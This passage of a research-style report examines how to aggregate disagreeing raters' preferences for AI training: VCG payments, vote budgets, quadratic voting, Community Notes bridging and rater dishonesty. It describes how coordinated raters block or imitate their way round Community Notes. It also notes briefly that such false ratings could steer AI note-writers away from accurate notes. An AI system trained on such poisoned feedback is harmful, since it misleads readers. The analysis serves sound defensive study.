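The payment is a version of VCG that accounts for the drift penalty. Each group pays the amount by which its participation lowers the rest of the objective, which is the other groups' total value minus the penalty. The lie gains group 1 about 0.06 in value but adds about 0.09 to its payment. Groups can't profit from inflating their membership either, so the platform doesn't need to check it.

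For the usual drift penalty, Sun and colleagues prove that any other truthful payment rule can differ from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. If the platform also never pays a group, no truthful rule can charge less than this one.

The method needs an objective that adds up the groups' values, so it doesn't extend to MaxMin-RLHF, whose objective depends only on the worst-off group. It also requires a lot of compute, because calculating each group's payment means retraining the system without that group. With a thousand individual raters, that would take a thousand extra training runs.

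Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The platform can compare the final system with versions saved during training, which requires no extra training runs but no longer guarantees truthfulness. Or it can stop the extra training runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may leave the platform owing money to some groups. Errors in measuring the reward models also weaken the guarantee. If no score is off by more than 0.05, a group can gain at most 0.1 per member by misreporting its reward model, on a scale where the best answer may be worth 1.

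The researchers tested the payments with Llama-2 7B, a small language model, and two simulated groups. In one task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In the other, the groups wanted different qualities in summaries. A group could inflate its membership or exaggerate how far its preferences differed from the other group's. Both lies gave it a system it liked better, but the payment rose by more than the gain, so telling the truth was best in every case. To save computing time, they chose among blends of existing models instead of training a new one for each report. The experiment shows that simple lies can benefit a group in a realistic system, but since no people took part, it doesn't show whether raters would understand the payment and respond to it.

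### Raters who report probabilities

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies VCG to individual raters. Each rater divides 100% among the answers to show how much they like each one. The developer combines these reports into a single set of percentages and trains the system on it.

Their example of a lie that benefits the rater uses a rule that takes the lowest percentage anyone gives each answer, then rescales these to total 100%. One rater honestly gives answer A 60% and B 40%, while all the others give A 20% and B 80%. The lowest percentages are 20% and 40%, so A ends up with a third. If the first rater instead reports about 87% for A and 13% for B, the result is exactly the 60% and 40% that rater wanted. This works no matter how many other raters there are.

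Park and colleagues use payments to remove the incentive to exaggerate. They assume that raters dislike a result in proportion to its distance from their own percentages. The developer picks the result with the smallest total distance and charges each rater for the extra distance their report imposes on the others. Park and colleagues prove that this mechanism is strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting, and that it maximises summed welfare.

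To see how the charge works, suppose three raters give A 20% and a fourth gives it 60%. The distance is the square of the gap, with percentages written as decimals. The developer then takes the average.

| Fourth rater's report for A | Result | Distance from the rater's true view | Charge | Total cost to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (truthful) | 30% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 40% | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

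Exaggerating brings the result closer to what the rater wants, but the charge rises by more than the rater gains. Even when everyone reports truthfully, the dissenter pays about nine times as much as each of the other three raters (0.03 compared with 0.0033), because the dissenter's report moves the result further from what the others want.

The guarantee also depends on the developer knowing how much raters dislike a given distance. If the fourth rater dislikes it twice as much as the developer assumes, that rater's total loss is 0.21 from reporting truthfully but 0.192 from reporting 84%. Raters can't report how much the question matters to them, so those who care more than the developer assumes still have a reason to exaggerate.

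Park and colleagues construct charges for a family of rules that can come arbitrarily close to the minimum rule in their example. This doesn't contradict the finding that VCG can't be extended to MaxMin-RLHF, because they choose a measure of distance for each rule under which it maximises summed welfare, while Sun and colleagues take the groups' values as given.

### Objections to charging raters

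VCG measures how much raters care by how much they would pay. A rater who would give 5 for Y but has only 2 to spend can't afford the charge of 3, while a rich rater can win with a mild preference. Payments could therefore disadvantage a minority that is poorer than the majority. The problem is smaller when the participants are departments of one company that draw on the same budget.

Strategyproofness also protects only against raters who act alone. Suppose three raters prefer X by 1 each and two prefer Y by 1 each. If both minority raters claim 5, Y wins by 10 to 3, and neither pays anything because Y would still win by 5 to 3 if either were removed. One person with two accounts could do this alone, but two people would have to trust each other, because if one reported truthfully, Y would still win and the other would pay 2 for a result worth 1 to them.

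The developer must also decide what to do with the money. Sharing it among the raters can bring back the incentive to lie. In the first example, dividing the payment of 3 equally would give each of the four raters 0.75. One of the three who want X could then claim 2.9 instead of 1. Y would still win, by 5 to 4.9, but the payment would rise to 4.9 and each share to about 1.23. Refunds avoid this problem only if a rater's report can't change that rater's own refund. If the developer keeps the money, it earns more when raters disagree.

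Companies normally pay raters, so charging them seems odd. Park and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't usually do this, but suggest that a government agency could impose the cost through taxes, or that a large AI company could adjust each rater's pay. The result on alternative payment rules supports the second suggestion. Since a fixed amount doesn't affect truthfulness, a developer could pay every rater a flat fee of 10 and deduct the VCG charge. In the first example, the rater who prefers Y would earn 7 and the others 10. This makes payments more practical, but it still means lower pay for truthful dissenters who change the result. (Paying raters for agreeing with each other is a different scheme, which the section on hired raters covers.)

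Kleine Buening and colleagues consider financial incentives often impractical, so they designed a method without them. VCG also requires knowing what every outcome is worth to a rater, but raters usually judge only particular answers. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), which deals with dividing resources, describes an earlier result for people who report only how costly each allocation was for them. VCG then encourages truthfulness only in the long run, as feedback accumulates.

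*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) replaces payments with weights that the platform adjusts over repeated rounds, because paying app users for every query would be costly to implement. Raters who misreport risk losing future influence instead of money. If the platform lowers a rater's weight for disagreeing with others, truthful dissenters also lose influence, as they do under a penalty for distance from the majority.

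### Spreading a budget over several questions

When votes are limited, raters who exaggerate on one question lose influence on others instead of paying money. Suppose five raters each have 10 points to spread over five questions, and the side with more points wins each question. The three majority raters each put 2 points on every question, giving their side 6 points per question. If the two minority raters put all their points on one question, they win it by 20 to 6, and the majority wins the other four.

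The minority doesn't need that many points. If it puts 7 points on each of two questions and 6 on a third, it wins two and ties one. The majority can defend any single question by putting 21 of its 30 points there, but this leaves only 9 for the other four.

A budget stops raters from claiming that every question matters enormously, because points they spend on one question can't be spent on another. However, the rule isn't strategyproof. A minority rater who cares most about question 1 may do better by putting points on question 2 if the majority is likely to spend heavily on question 1. Raters also gain by saving points on questions their side will win anyway, similarly to how raters gain by hiding support for a popular answer under proportional approval voting.

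### Storable votes

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed a version of this idea, called storable votes, in 2005. Each voter has one regular vote for every proposal and a stock of bonus votes to add whenever they like. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) studies what happens when the same minority opposes the same majority on every proposal.

In their opening example, 55 citizens want three proposals to pass and 45 want them all to fail. Winning on the first, second and third proposals is worth 3, 2 and 1 to each majority member, and 1, 2 and 3 to each minority member. Majority voting passes all three, for a total value of 330. If the minority won on the third, the total would rise to 410. The majority wouldn't trade votes to reach this result, because it already wins on all three.

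Casella and colleagues recruited students at three American universities for the experiments and paid them according to the results. Most committees had three majority members and two minority members, and one session used groups of five and four. Each committee voted on two proposals in turn, and each voter had two bonus votes. A computer drew how much winning was worth to each voter, from 1 to 100. After seeing their value for the first proposal, voters decided how many bonus votes to use on it, and the rest automatically went to the second. In some sessions each voter had a separate value, while in others all members of a group shared one.

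The minority would have won nothing under majority voting. The table shows how often the minority won with storable votes and how much its members earned compared with majority members.

| Committees | Predicted share of proposals won | Actual share won | Minority member's payoff as a share of a majority member's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 2, separate values | 19% | about 15% | 16–20% |
| 5 against 4, separate values | 25% | about 23% | 30% |
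| 3 against 2, shared values | 25% | 22–26% | 32–44% |

The effect on total welfare depended on whether group members shared the same values. Casella and colleagues measured welfare as a share of the possible improvement over deciding at random. With separate values, storable votes scored 10 percentage points below majority voting, close to the predicted loss of 9. With shared values, they scored 2 points above it, compared with a predicted gain of 7. Even a 7-point gain would raise total payoffs by only about 2%, so storable votes mainly transferred some benefits from the majority to the minority, with little overall loss.

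Participants could get these results without working out the ideal strategy. Most cast more votes when they cared more. With separate values, half the participants broke this pattern in no more than 10% of their decisions, compared with about 67% for someone voting at random over many rounds. Majority members often split their bonus votes evenly, which reduced their payoff only slightly. With shared values, a minority member who split votes evenly could expect to lose half their payoff.

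Storable votes are not strategyproof, although voters have no reason to vote against the side they prefer. In the predicted equilibrium with separate values, someone with a value of 51 uses both bonus votes on the first proposal, and someone with a value of 49 uses neither. The number of votes cast therefore exaggerates small differences in how much people care, and the best number to cast depends on what others do.

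The protection also depends on the minority's size. With two proposals and shared values, a minority that makes up less than 40% of the committee never wins in the predicted equilibrium. The groups of two out of five were exactly at this threshold. With separate values, the threshold is 25%. More proposals and bonus votes can help smaller groups, but Casella and colleagues find that there may also be equilibria in which everyone spreads their votes evenly and the minority always loses.

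On large panels, the welfare argument for storable votes applies only to minorities whose members feel strongly about the same questions. If each person's strength of preference is independent of everyone else's, the average strength in both groups is nearly the same on every question, so the minority rarely cares much more than the majority.

Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, used survey responses to estimate how a bonus vote would have changed the results of several contests. When the minority felt particularly strongly, it had a 15–30% chance of winning at least one contest, and its victories raised total welfare 85–95% of the time. When both sides felt equally strongly, the benefit was smaller and less consistent. The results were simulated, so they don't show how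 people would have voted with real bonus votes.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting makes each additional vote on the same question more expensive. The cost in credits is the square of the number of votes, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. If fractional votes are allowed, a rater who spends 10 credits on one question gets about 3.2 votes, and a rater who spends 2 gets about 1.4.

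In the example with five questions, the two minority raters would still win their chosen question under quadratic voting, but by 6.3 votes to 4.2 instead of 20 points to 6. A single minority rater would lose it by 3.2 to 4.2, but would win by 10 to 6 with ordinary points. Quadratic voting therefore makes it harder for a very small group to win by concentrating its votes.

Quadratic voting also gives raters a reason to show how much each question matters to them. With ordinary points, a rater who thinks every point is equally likely to change the result should put them all on the question they care about most. With quadratic voting, the next vote on that question soon uses more of the budget than a first vote on another question. If votes on every question are equally likely to change the result, a rater does best by casting twice as many votes on a question that matters twice as much.

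Some questions are closer than others, and a rater who can tell which ones has a reason to move credits to them. Quadratic voting therefore limits exaggeration but is not strategyproof. Raters can also gain by cooperating. Suppose two raters have 10 credits each and care about different questions. Alone, each can cast about 3.2 votes on their own question. If both spend 5 credits on each question, together they cast about 4.5 votes on each. A single rater can also cast about 4.5 votes on one question by opening a second account, even if they have to divide the original 10 credits between the two accounts.

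A fixed stock of credits gives all raters the same total influence, even if some care much more about the whole set of questions. If the developer sold extra credits, raters could express this difference, but their influence would again depend on their ability to pay.

### Linking decisions

In 2007, Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein developed a stricter budget, which links many decisions by limiting how often a person can give each kind of report. Suppose the developer knows that raters feel strongly about a fifth of questions on average. Each rater then judges 100 questions and must mark exactly 20 as important. A rater who marks an unimportant question must leave out an important one, so they have little reason to do it.

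Such a quota can force even honest raters to misreport. A rater who feels strongly about 24 of the 100 questions has to leave out four of them, and one who feels strongly about 16 has to add four. If each question independently has a one-in-five chance of mattering to a rater, the typical mismatch is about 4% of the questions when there are 100 and 0.4% when there are 10,000. Casella and colleagues say the result approaches the best possible outcome as the number of decisions grows, which simpler storable votes generally don't achieve. The guarantee is therefore approximate and applies to long series of decisions, so it doesn't make each decision strategyproof.

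However, the developer needs to know a great deal in advance. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005), in the working-paper version of *Minorities and Storable Votes*, call the informational requirements severe. This matters especially for minorities, because a quota based on the average rater may not suit them. If members of a minority really feel strongly about 40 questions in 100, a limit of 20 makes them hide half of those strong preferences, and the developer can't tell these members apart from raters who exaggerate.

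Preference learning complicates all of these budgets because they assume that each question has its own result. With a reward model, a rater who spends 10 points on one joke may change how the system handles humour everywhere. Raters would then save their points for comparisons that affect many other answers, whether or not they cared about the answers being compared. A developer could avoid this by using budgets only for a short list of separate policy decisions, such as whether the system should give medical advice or use profanity.

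## Community Notes: requiring agreement across opposing groups

Vote budgets let a minority win a few of the decisions it cares about most. A rule can also let a minority block anything that only the majority supports. Community Notes, a fact-checking programme on the social network X (formerly Twitter), works roughly this way. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. According to X's help page as of June 2026, a note appears publicly if enough contributors from different points of view rate it helpful. X looks for agreement between contributors who have sometimes disagreed in the past, rather than applying majority rule, according to a September 2024 copy of the programme's guide. Researchers call this approach bridging, or bridging-based ranking.

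Twitter (now X) launched the programme as Birdwatch in 2021. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that by June 2025 the public data contained 133 million ratings from 1.15 million people on 1.87 million notes. YouTube, TikTok and Meta have since started similar programmes. The raters mostly judge notes rather than a chatbot's answers, but the programme must also combine the views of people who disagree. Because X publishes the programme's code and data, outsiders can test how the rule behaves.

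### The scoring model

Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The program predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = general level + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Each viewpoint is a positive or negative number on a single scale. The last term raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The program finds the numbers that best fit all the ratings at once, without using any information about raters' politics. In practice, the scale tends to match the main political divide.

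The program also penalises large values, which keeps its estimates near zero until it has enough ratings. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint. Suppose every rater of a note has a viewpoint of 1 and they all like it. Their support could mean that the note is helpful or that it suits their side. The penalties make the program attribute five-sixths of the support to viewpoint and one-sixth to helpfulness.

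In the code that X published in June 2025, the basic test for showing a note was a helpfulness score above 0.4 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5. X applies further checks, which can delay or block a note that passes.

### How a note with more support can lose

Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Eighty have a viewpoint of 1, 20 have a viewpoint of −1, and none are unusually lenient or harsh. The general level is 0.17, the value Truong and colleagues obtained from X's full data. If we treat these numbers as fixed and leave out the penalties, a note's helpfulness score is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.17. Its viewpoint is half the difference between those rates.

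| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the 80 | 78 | 56 |
| Helpful ratings from the 20 | 2 | 14 |
| Total helpful ratings | 80 | 70 |
| Average of the two approval rates | 54% | 70% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.44 | 0 |
| Result | Not shown | Shown |

Each side's approval rate counts equally, so a member of the smaller side has four times as much influence on the helpfulness score as a member of the larger one. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) describes the model as giving all raters equal influence after it allows for viewpoint. But the program estimates the note's viewpoint and helpfulness score together from the same ratings, which increases the smaller side's influence. The effect resembles giving extra weight to a group inferred from its answers, except that no developer sets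 the weight.

The minority can make it harder for notes it dislikes to be displayed, but it isn't guaranteed a share of the notes that X displays. A note that only the minority likes also fails. The minority's power to block notes is weaker than a veto, because strong support on one side can partly make up for weak support on the other. In this example, Note A would pass if four of the 20 rated it helpful instead of two.

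The program gives this protection only to a minority on its own scale. Suppose a tenth of raters share an unusual view about medicine but are spread evenly across the political divide. The program gives them no extra influence, and they can't block a note that both political sides support.

### Blocking and imitation

Raters can block a note by rating it unhelpful even though they privately find it accurate and useful, perhaps because it corrects a politician they support. In the example, note B fails if six of its 14 supporters on the smaller side do this, or if 21 of its supporters on the larger side do. Under a simple majority count, 20 of the note's 70 supporters would have to switch to produce even a tie.

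X can't easily remove this power, because it comes from the same feature that protects the minority. If every rating counted equally, the six false ratings would only reduce note B's support from 70% to 64%. But note A would then beat note B, even though 18 of the 20 raters on the smaller side reject note A. X also can't tell from a "not helpful" rating whether it is honest.

A rater can also imitate the other side. The program infers viewpoints from past ratings, so someone who rates as the opposing camp does will eventually seem to belong to it. Their support for their own side's notes then looks like agreement across the divide. This is slower than blocking, and the ratings that build the false record also help notes the rater dislikes. A newcomer's estimated viewpoint stays near zero until they have rated enough notes. Goyal and colleagues point out that this makes newcomers look like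 the neutral raters whose opinions carry particular weight.

When most of a note's raters lean one way, an honest "helpful" rating from the most extreme of them can lower the note's helpfulness score, because the program then attributes more of the note's support to viewpoint. The basic formula is therefore not strategyproof, even for a rater who cares about only one note.

### Simulations of biased and hostile raters

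Nobody knows the true helpfulness of real notes or the motives of real raters, so Truong and colleagues tested X's code on simulated notes and raters. Most of their datasets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.84 million ratings, with the ratings distributed among notes and raters much as they are on X. They generated the ratings from the same formula that X's code assumes, which should have made its task easier.

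The program published all but 1.3% of the helpful notes when 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes. With realistically sparse ratings and honest raters, it missed roughly 30–40% of the helpful notes in the most favourable conditions and more than 80% when raters varied greatly in leniency. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful.

The researchers then added raters who deliberately gave low ratings to helpful notes. Some did this to any helpful note, without coordinating. When they made up about 12% of all raters and did it every time, the program published no helpful notes, though this result comes from a single simulated dataset for each setting. Others targeted only notes with one viewpoint, in a test repeated 100 times. With about 20% of raters taking part, the share of targeted notes that the program published fell from around 20% to 1%,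 while other notes were largely unaffected. Polarisation and a habit of rating mostly one side's notes lowered the number of hostile raters needed. Depending on the conditions, 5% to 19% of raters were enough to suppress 90% of the helpful notes they targeted.

These thresholds don't translate directly to X. The simulation picked hostile raters at random, so they came from both sides, and their low ratings could not be explained by viewpoint. A real campaign is more likely to come from one camp, and its low ratings would partly shift the estimate of the note's viewpoint instead of the estimate of its helpfulness. The simulated hostile raters could also tell fairly well which notes were truly helpful.

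However, 5% of X's raters would be more than 57,000 people, and a real group doesn't need that many. Notes in the June 2025 data averaged 71 ratings each, so 14 people rating the same typical note could supply about a fifth of its ratings. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) analyses the public data from 2021 to 2025 and finds that activity is highly concentrated among a small minority of users.

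### Evidence from the platform

The clearest reported case is from the 2024 British election. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* identifies five accounts that regularly wrote notes saying that no correction was needed on posts by Rishi Sunak, then the prime minister, and others tied to the Conservative Party. The five accounts also gave low ratings to 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. Across 84 posts, displayed corrective notes were removed from view more often than usual.

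Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts. The group's arguments were sometimes right, and some of its efforts failed. A higher rate of removal also doesn't prove that five people caused every removal. The two main parties and X did not respond to Indicator's questions before publication.

Organisers have also recruited raters in public. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a particular note as unhelpful. The note had reached "helpful" status about three hours after its author proposed it, and lost that status after about a day. The timing suggests that the appeal worked, but later raters might have rejected the note anyway. The Tow Center, a journalism research group, found at least twenty other such appeals from this channel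 and one other.

Most notes are never published, but not necessarily because of manipulation. Truong and colleagues cite figures that X published 8.3% of the notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. A rule that requires agreement will also leave many notes unpublished when the two sides honestly disagree. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) compared 1.9 million notes with political data from 13 countries. They attribute the shortage of notes on polarising content to the design itself. We therefore can't infer from low publication rates how much strategic blocking takes place.

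### What the safeguards can catch

While the programme was still called Birdwatch, Twitter's *Challenges* page described coordinated manipulation as a "crucial risk" for open rating systems. X has since added several defences, most of which are better at stopping false support than false opposition.

According to its documentation of 18 March 2025, X holds back every note for at least 30 minutes after it first qualifies. If a separate model predicts that the note will lose its "helpful" status, X can wait up to 180 minutes for more ratings. The model uses information on whether ratings arrived in a sudden burst and how raters treated other notes on the same post. X allows the model to hold back up to 60% of the notes that eventually keep their status. The delay would not have helped with the Telegram appeal, because the note took a day to lose its status afterwards.

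X has also announced a check on whether a note about to be rated helpful scores significantly lower among raters the platform sampled at random. Organised supporters can't choose who is in that sample, so the check makes imitation harder. But it applies only to notes that are about to pass, so it doesn't help a note that a group has already blocked.

According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, contributors to its version must submit ten ratings before any of their ratings count. This requirement gives the program some evidence of a newcomer's viewpoint and means that using new accounts takes slightly more effort. Meta's Oversight Board recommends keeping the program out of countries with a history of large disinformation networks, at least at first.

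### Reputation and honest dissenters

X also makes contributors earn a reputation. Under the 2022 rules, contributors began with a rating score of zero and had to reach five before they could write notes (Twitter, *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process, more visible notes*, 2022). The score rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't (*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, 2025).

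A stricter filter discards all of a person's ratings unless at least two-thirds of them match the "helpful" or "unhelpful" status that the program gave the notes. An honest rater who disagrees with the outcome on four notes out of ten loses their influence on the other six.

Ordinary partisans are fairly safe from this filter, because a note that divides the two sides usually stays in a third category, "needs more ratings", and so has no verdict for them to contradict. In one version of its documentation, X also required low ratings from both sides before an additional rule could mark a note as unhelpful. The filter mainly affects people who reject what both sides accept, such as a specialist who spots an error in a popular note, or the medical dissenters in the earlier example. The safeguard encourages these people to misreport, because they can protect their standing by rating notes the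 way they expect others to.

A group that succeeds in blocking a note largely avoids being penalized for it. Its members' records suffer if they rate a note low and X shows it anyway, but if they keep the note in the third category, there is no verdict against them. In the simulation, the filter caught most hostile raters while they were few, but it stopped working once they reached about 12% of the population, because by then they had shifted the verdicts that the filter checked their ratings against.

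Goyal and colleagues propose adding gradual weights to the scoring formula, so that raters no longer all count equally towards a note's helpfulness. For each rater, the formula multiplies the note's helpfulness by a number that measures how closely the rater's past ratings follow the notes' estimated quality, after allowing for leniency and viewpoint. This number starts near 1 for everyone. It drifts towards 0 for raters who always give the same answer, rate at random or follow party lines, so they lose influence over helpfulness scores.

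The researchers tested their model on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 American presidential election. On widely rated notes, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the existing model to reach the same accuracy. They had no independent measure of quality, so they judged accuracy by how quickly estimates settled. When they added simulated coordinated attacks to the real data, the targeted notes' scores moved substantially less than under the existing model.

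They also tried the simpler method of trusting raters whose behaviour the model predicts well. This gave the most weight to the most extreme partisans, because their ratings are the easiest to predict.

The method does not penalize raters for disagreeing along the main political divide, because it removes the effect of viewpoint before weighting them. But a rater who consistently departs from the shared estimate of quality for other reasons can end up with a weight of 0, whether they are careless, hostile or correct. Goyal and colleagues say that their result covers naive attacks but does not make the rule strategyproof. Because the weight depends on a rater's whole record, someone who rates most notes honestly keeps nearly all of their influence when they misreport on a few.

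### Ratings of notes written by AI

X began accepting notes written by AI systems in July 2025. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. X judges these notes by whether people with different points of view find them helpful, so it now also uses the bridging rule to evaluate AI outputs.

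The best-performing AI writers can also see how people rated their earlier notes, which X says helps them learn and improve. This brings the programme closer to preference learning. A group that uses false ratings to block one accurate note could also teach an AI writer to avoid similar notes, including on posts the group never sees.

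## Whether hired raters misreport in practice

Community Notes raters choose which notes to judge, often care who wins the argument, and can read the code that combines their ratings. People hired to compare a chatbot's answers are in a different position. To misreport as the theory describes, they would need some idea of how the developer combines answers, a reason to care about the result, and enough influence to change it.

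### How rating work is organised

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) reports that major developers employ teams of full-time annotators. Some also collect choices from ordinary users. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better.

Developers can check hired raters by asking golden questions, whose correct answers the developers already know, and by repeating questions to see whether a rater answers consistently. Neither check works well on users, who write their own questions and have no obligation to answer carefully. But users know what they wanted from an answer, and they will keep using the system, so they have more reason than hired raters to care how it behaves.

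The usual way of processing these choices gives minority views little influence. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice as training reward models to predict the majority's label, while removing or giving less weight to items that divide raters.

Companies publish little about what they currently pay raters or what they tell raters about how their choices are combined. A rater who knows only that their choices help train a system can't tell whether the developer protects minority views, let alone which false answers would exploit that protection. Exaggerating takes less knowledge, but a hired rater earns the same however the system turns out and risks losing work by failing a quality check. The rater also has little influence, since one of 2,000 equally weighted raters can barely move an average.

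Hired raters therefore have little reason to lie in order to steer the system. They may still lie to get the work.

### False claims of group membership

Chandler and Paolacci's *Lie for a Dime* (2017) reports four studies on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. A substantial number of participants misrepresented their demographic traits or the products they owned in order to qualify. Some studies stated the requirement. In others, participants worked it out after being turned away or from experience with similar studies.

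Hydock (2017), in *Assessing and overcoming participant dishonesty in online data collection*, measured how announcing an eligibility requirement affects misreporting. He advertised a seven-minute survey that paid 50 cents and compared participants' claims with a database of about 45,000 past workers. When the advertisement asked for women only, 31 of the 240 participants who were in the database (12.9%) had previously said they were men. Nine of the 31 said so again in the new survey, so they probably missed or ignored the requirement. The other 22 (9.2% of the 240) appear to have lied.

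In a second version, people earned 10 cents for answering 12 background questions without knowing which one decided eligibility. Only four of the 208 participants with records (1.9%) had previously said they were men. When Hydock repeated the comparison with people over 35, the figures were 10.5% with an open requirement and 0% with a hidden one. Paying all 582 people who took the first background questionnaire cost only about $58 and produced 301 participants.

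A randomised study of flu vaccination, described in Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie*, found similar behaviour outside Mechanical Turk. In the control group, 52.2% of people reported a recent flu shot. The figure was 62–63% among people told they needed one to join a paid study, and 42–47% among those told a shot would exclude them. The researchers estimated that 10.5% to 22.8% lied, which matches the share of otherwise ineligible people who would have had to change their answer to produce these differences. Offering $20 instead of $5 did not increase lying.

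Even when few people lie about belonging to a small group, they can outnumber its real members. Suppose a group makes up 2% of a pool of 1,000 people, and 5% of everyone else falsely claims to belong to it. There are then 20 real members and 49 impostors, so 71% of the people claiming membership are lying. If the real members want a caution setting of 2 and the impostors want 8, the average for the group is 6.3. Giving this group extra weight would mostly strengthen the majority, even if nobody lied in order to influence the system.

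This assumes that impostors answer the remaining questions honestly. The flu study supports this, since the researchers saw no evidence that lying about eligibility affected later answers, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Other impostors, whom survey researchers call bogus respondents, make no effort to answer truthfully. They are a particular problem in opt-in surveys, which recruit volunteers through advertisements and email lists instead of drawing people at random.

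Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) analyzed more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources and found that about 4–7% of respondents in the widely used opt-in sources were bogus. These respondents tended to choose positive answers rather than answer at random. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, later asked 11,114 opt-in respondents about four things that almost nobody could truthfully claim, including a visit to the International Space Station, and 18% claimed at least one. The two studies used different tests, so their rates don't show a trend.

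Mercer concludes that insincere respondents tend to claim to be young or Hispanic, probably falsely in many cases. In a 2022 experiment described in Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 24% of opt-in respondents who called themselves Hispanic claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, compared with 2% of other respondents. The true share of Americans with such a licence rounds to zero.

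Such claims can make a minority view look far more common than it is. In an opt-in poll from December 2023, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question a month later, 3% of adults under 30 agreed, the same as in every other age group. A developer who gave extra weight to young adults in the opt-in sample would have amplified a view that few young adults hold.

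Checking identity can make the sample worse. Mercer asked respondents for a name and address and kept only those who matched a national voter file. This removed 64% of the sample and slightly increased the estimated error. People who refused to give their details were more credible than those who agreed. Only 3% of those who refused answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Trap questions did better because they excluded people for their answers, not for withholding personal details.

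Asking for proof of a trait also quickly shrinks the sample. Wessling, Huber and Netzer describe a study for people who had written more than ten reviews on Yelp, a site for rating businesses. Almost 900 workers started it, and all but 33 dropped out when asked for a screenshot. Some of those who dropped out may have been real reviewers who didn't want the trouble.

None of these studies tested full-time AI raters, whose employers know who they are and can ask for documents. The evidence applies more directly to developers who recruit anonymous workers for short tasks, especially when they advertise for a scarce group.

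### When agreement pays

Quality checks can push hired raters towards the majority. If a developer pays raters for matching the majority's label, a dissenter earns more by predicting that label than by answering honestly. Golden questions have the same effect when the answer marked correct is a matter of opinion. A dissenter who wants to keep the job hides the disagreement, rather than exaggerating it to gain influence as a strategic dissenter usually does.

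Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose weighting raters by accuracy. Each rater reports the probability that answer A is better than answer B. The developer trains on the weighted average of these reports, then observes which answer customers actually prefer and updates every rater's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

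The error is the difference between the rater's report and the customers' choice (1 for A, 0 for B), and α sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a rater thinks customers will choose A 80% of the time. Reporting 80% gives an expected squared error of 0.16, while exaggerating to 100% gives 0.20. A rater who wants to keep as much weight as possible should therefore report their true forecast.

Hao and Duan's proof treats a rater's own preference and their forecast of customers' choices as the same number, but the two differ for a dissenter who knows the majority's taste. Suppose one of five raters would personally choose A only 10% of the time but knows that customers choose it 80% of the time. Reporting 10% gives an expected squared error of 0.65. For five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. If the other four raters report 80%, the honest dissenter's share of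 the total weight falls from 20% to about 7% after 20 rounds and 0.05% after 100. The dissenter would keep a 20% share by also reporting 80%, but that weight would then support the majority's answer.

The result also depends on raters wanting weight for its own sake. Under the same assumption, Hao and Duan find that even the median encourages misreporting, because raters shift their reports towards one another's to improve their chance of being the median. A rater who instead cares about how the system behaves could forecast accurately on most questions and use the weight they gain to influence a few that matter. Hao and Duan tested the scheme on randomly generated preferences, so they have no evidence of how people would respond to it.

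### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

Peer-prediction payments are meant to reward honest answers when nobody can check them, without simply paying for agreement. The best-known version is the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts what share of the panel will give each answer. The payment for an answer is

log(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

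where the average is a geometric mean. A second payment rewards accurate predictions. The method relies on people treating their own view as evidence about others, so that those who hold a minority view expect it to be more common than everyone else does.

Suppose 70% of a large panel prefers A and 30% prefers B. Raters who prefer A predict that 20% will choose B, and raters who prefer B predict 40%. The geometric average of the predictions is 24.6% for B and 73.4% for A. The table compares the payments for a rater who prefers B.

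| Answer given | Chance of matching another rater drawn at random | Truth-serum payment |
|---|---|---|
| B (honest) | 30% | +0.20 |
| A (copies the majority) | 70% | −0.05 |

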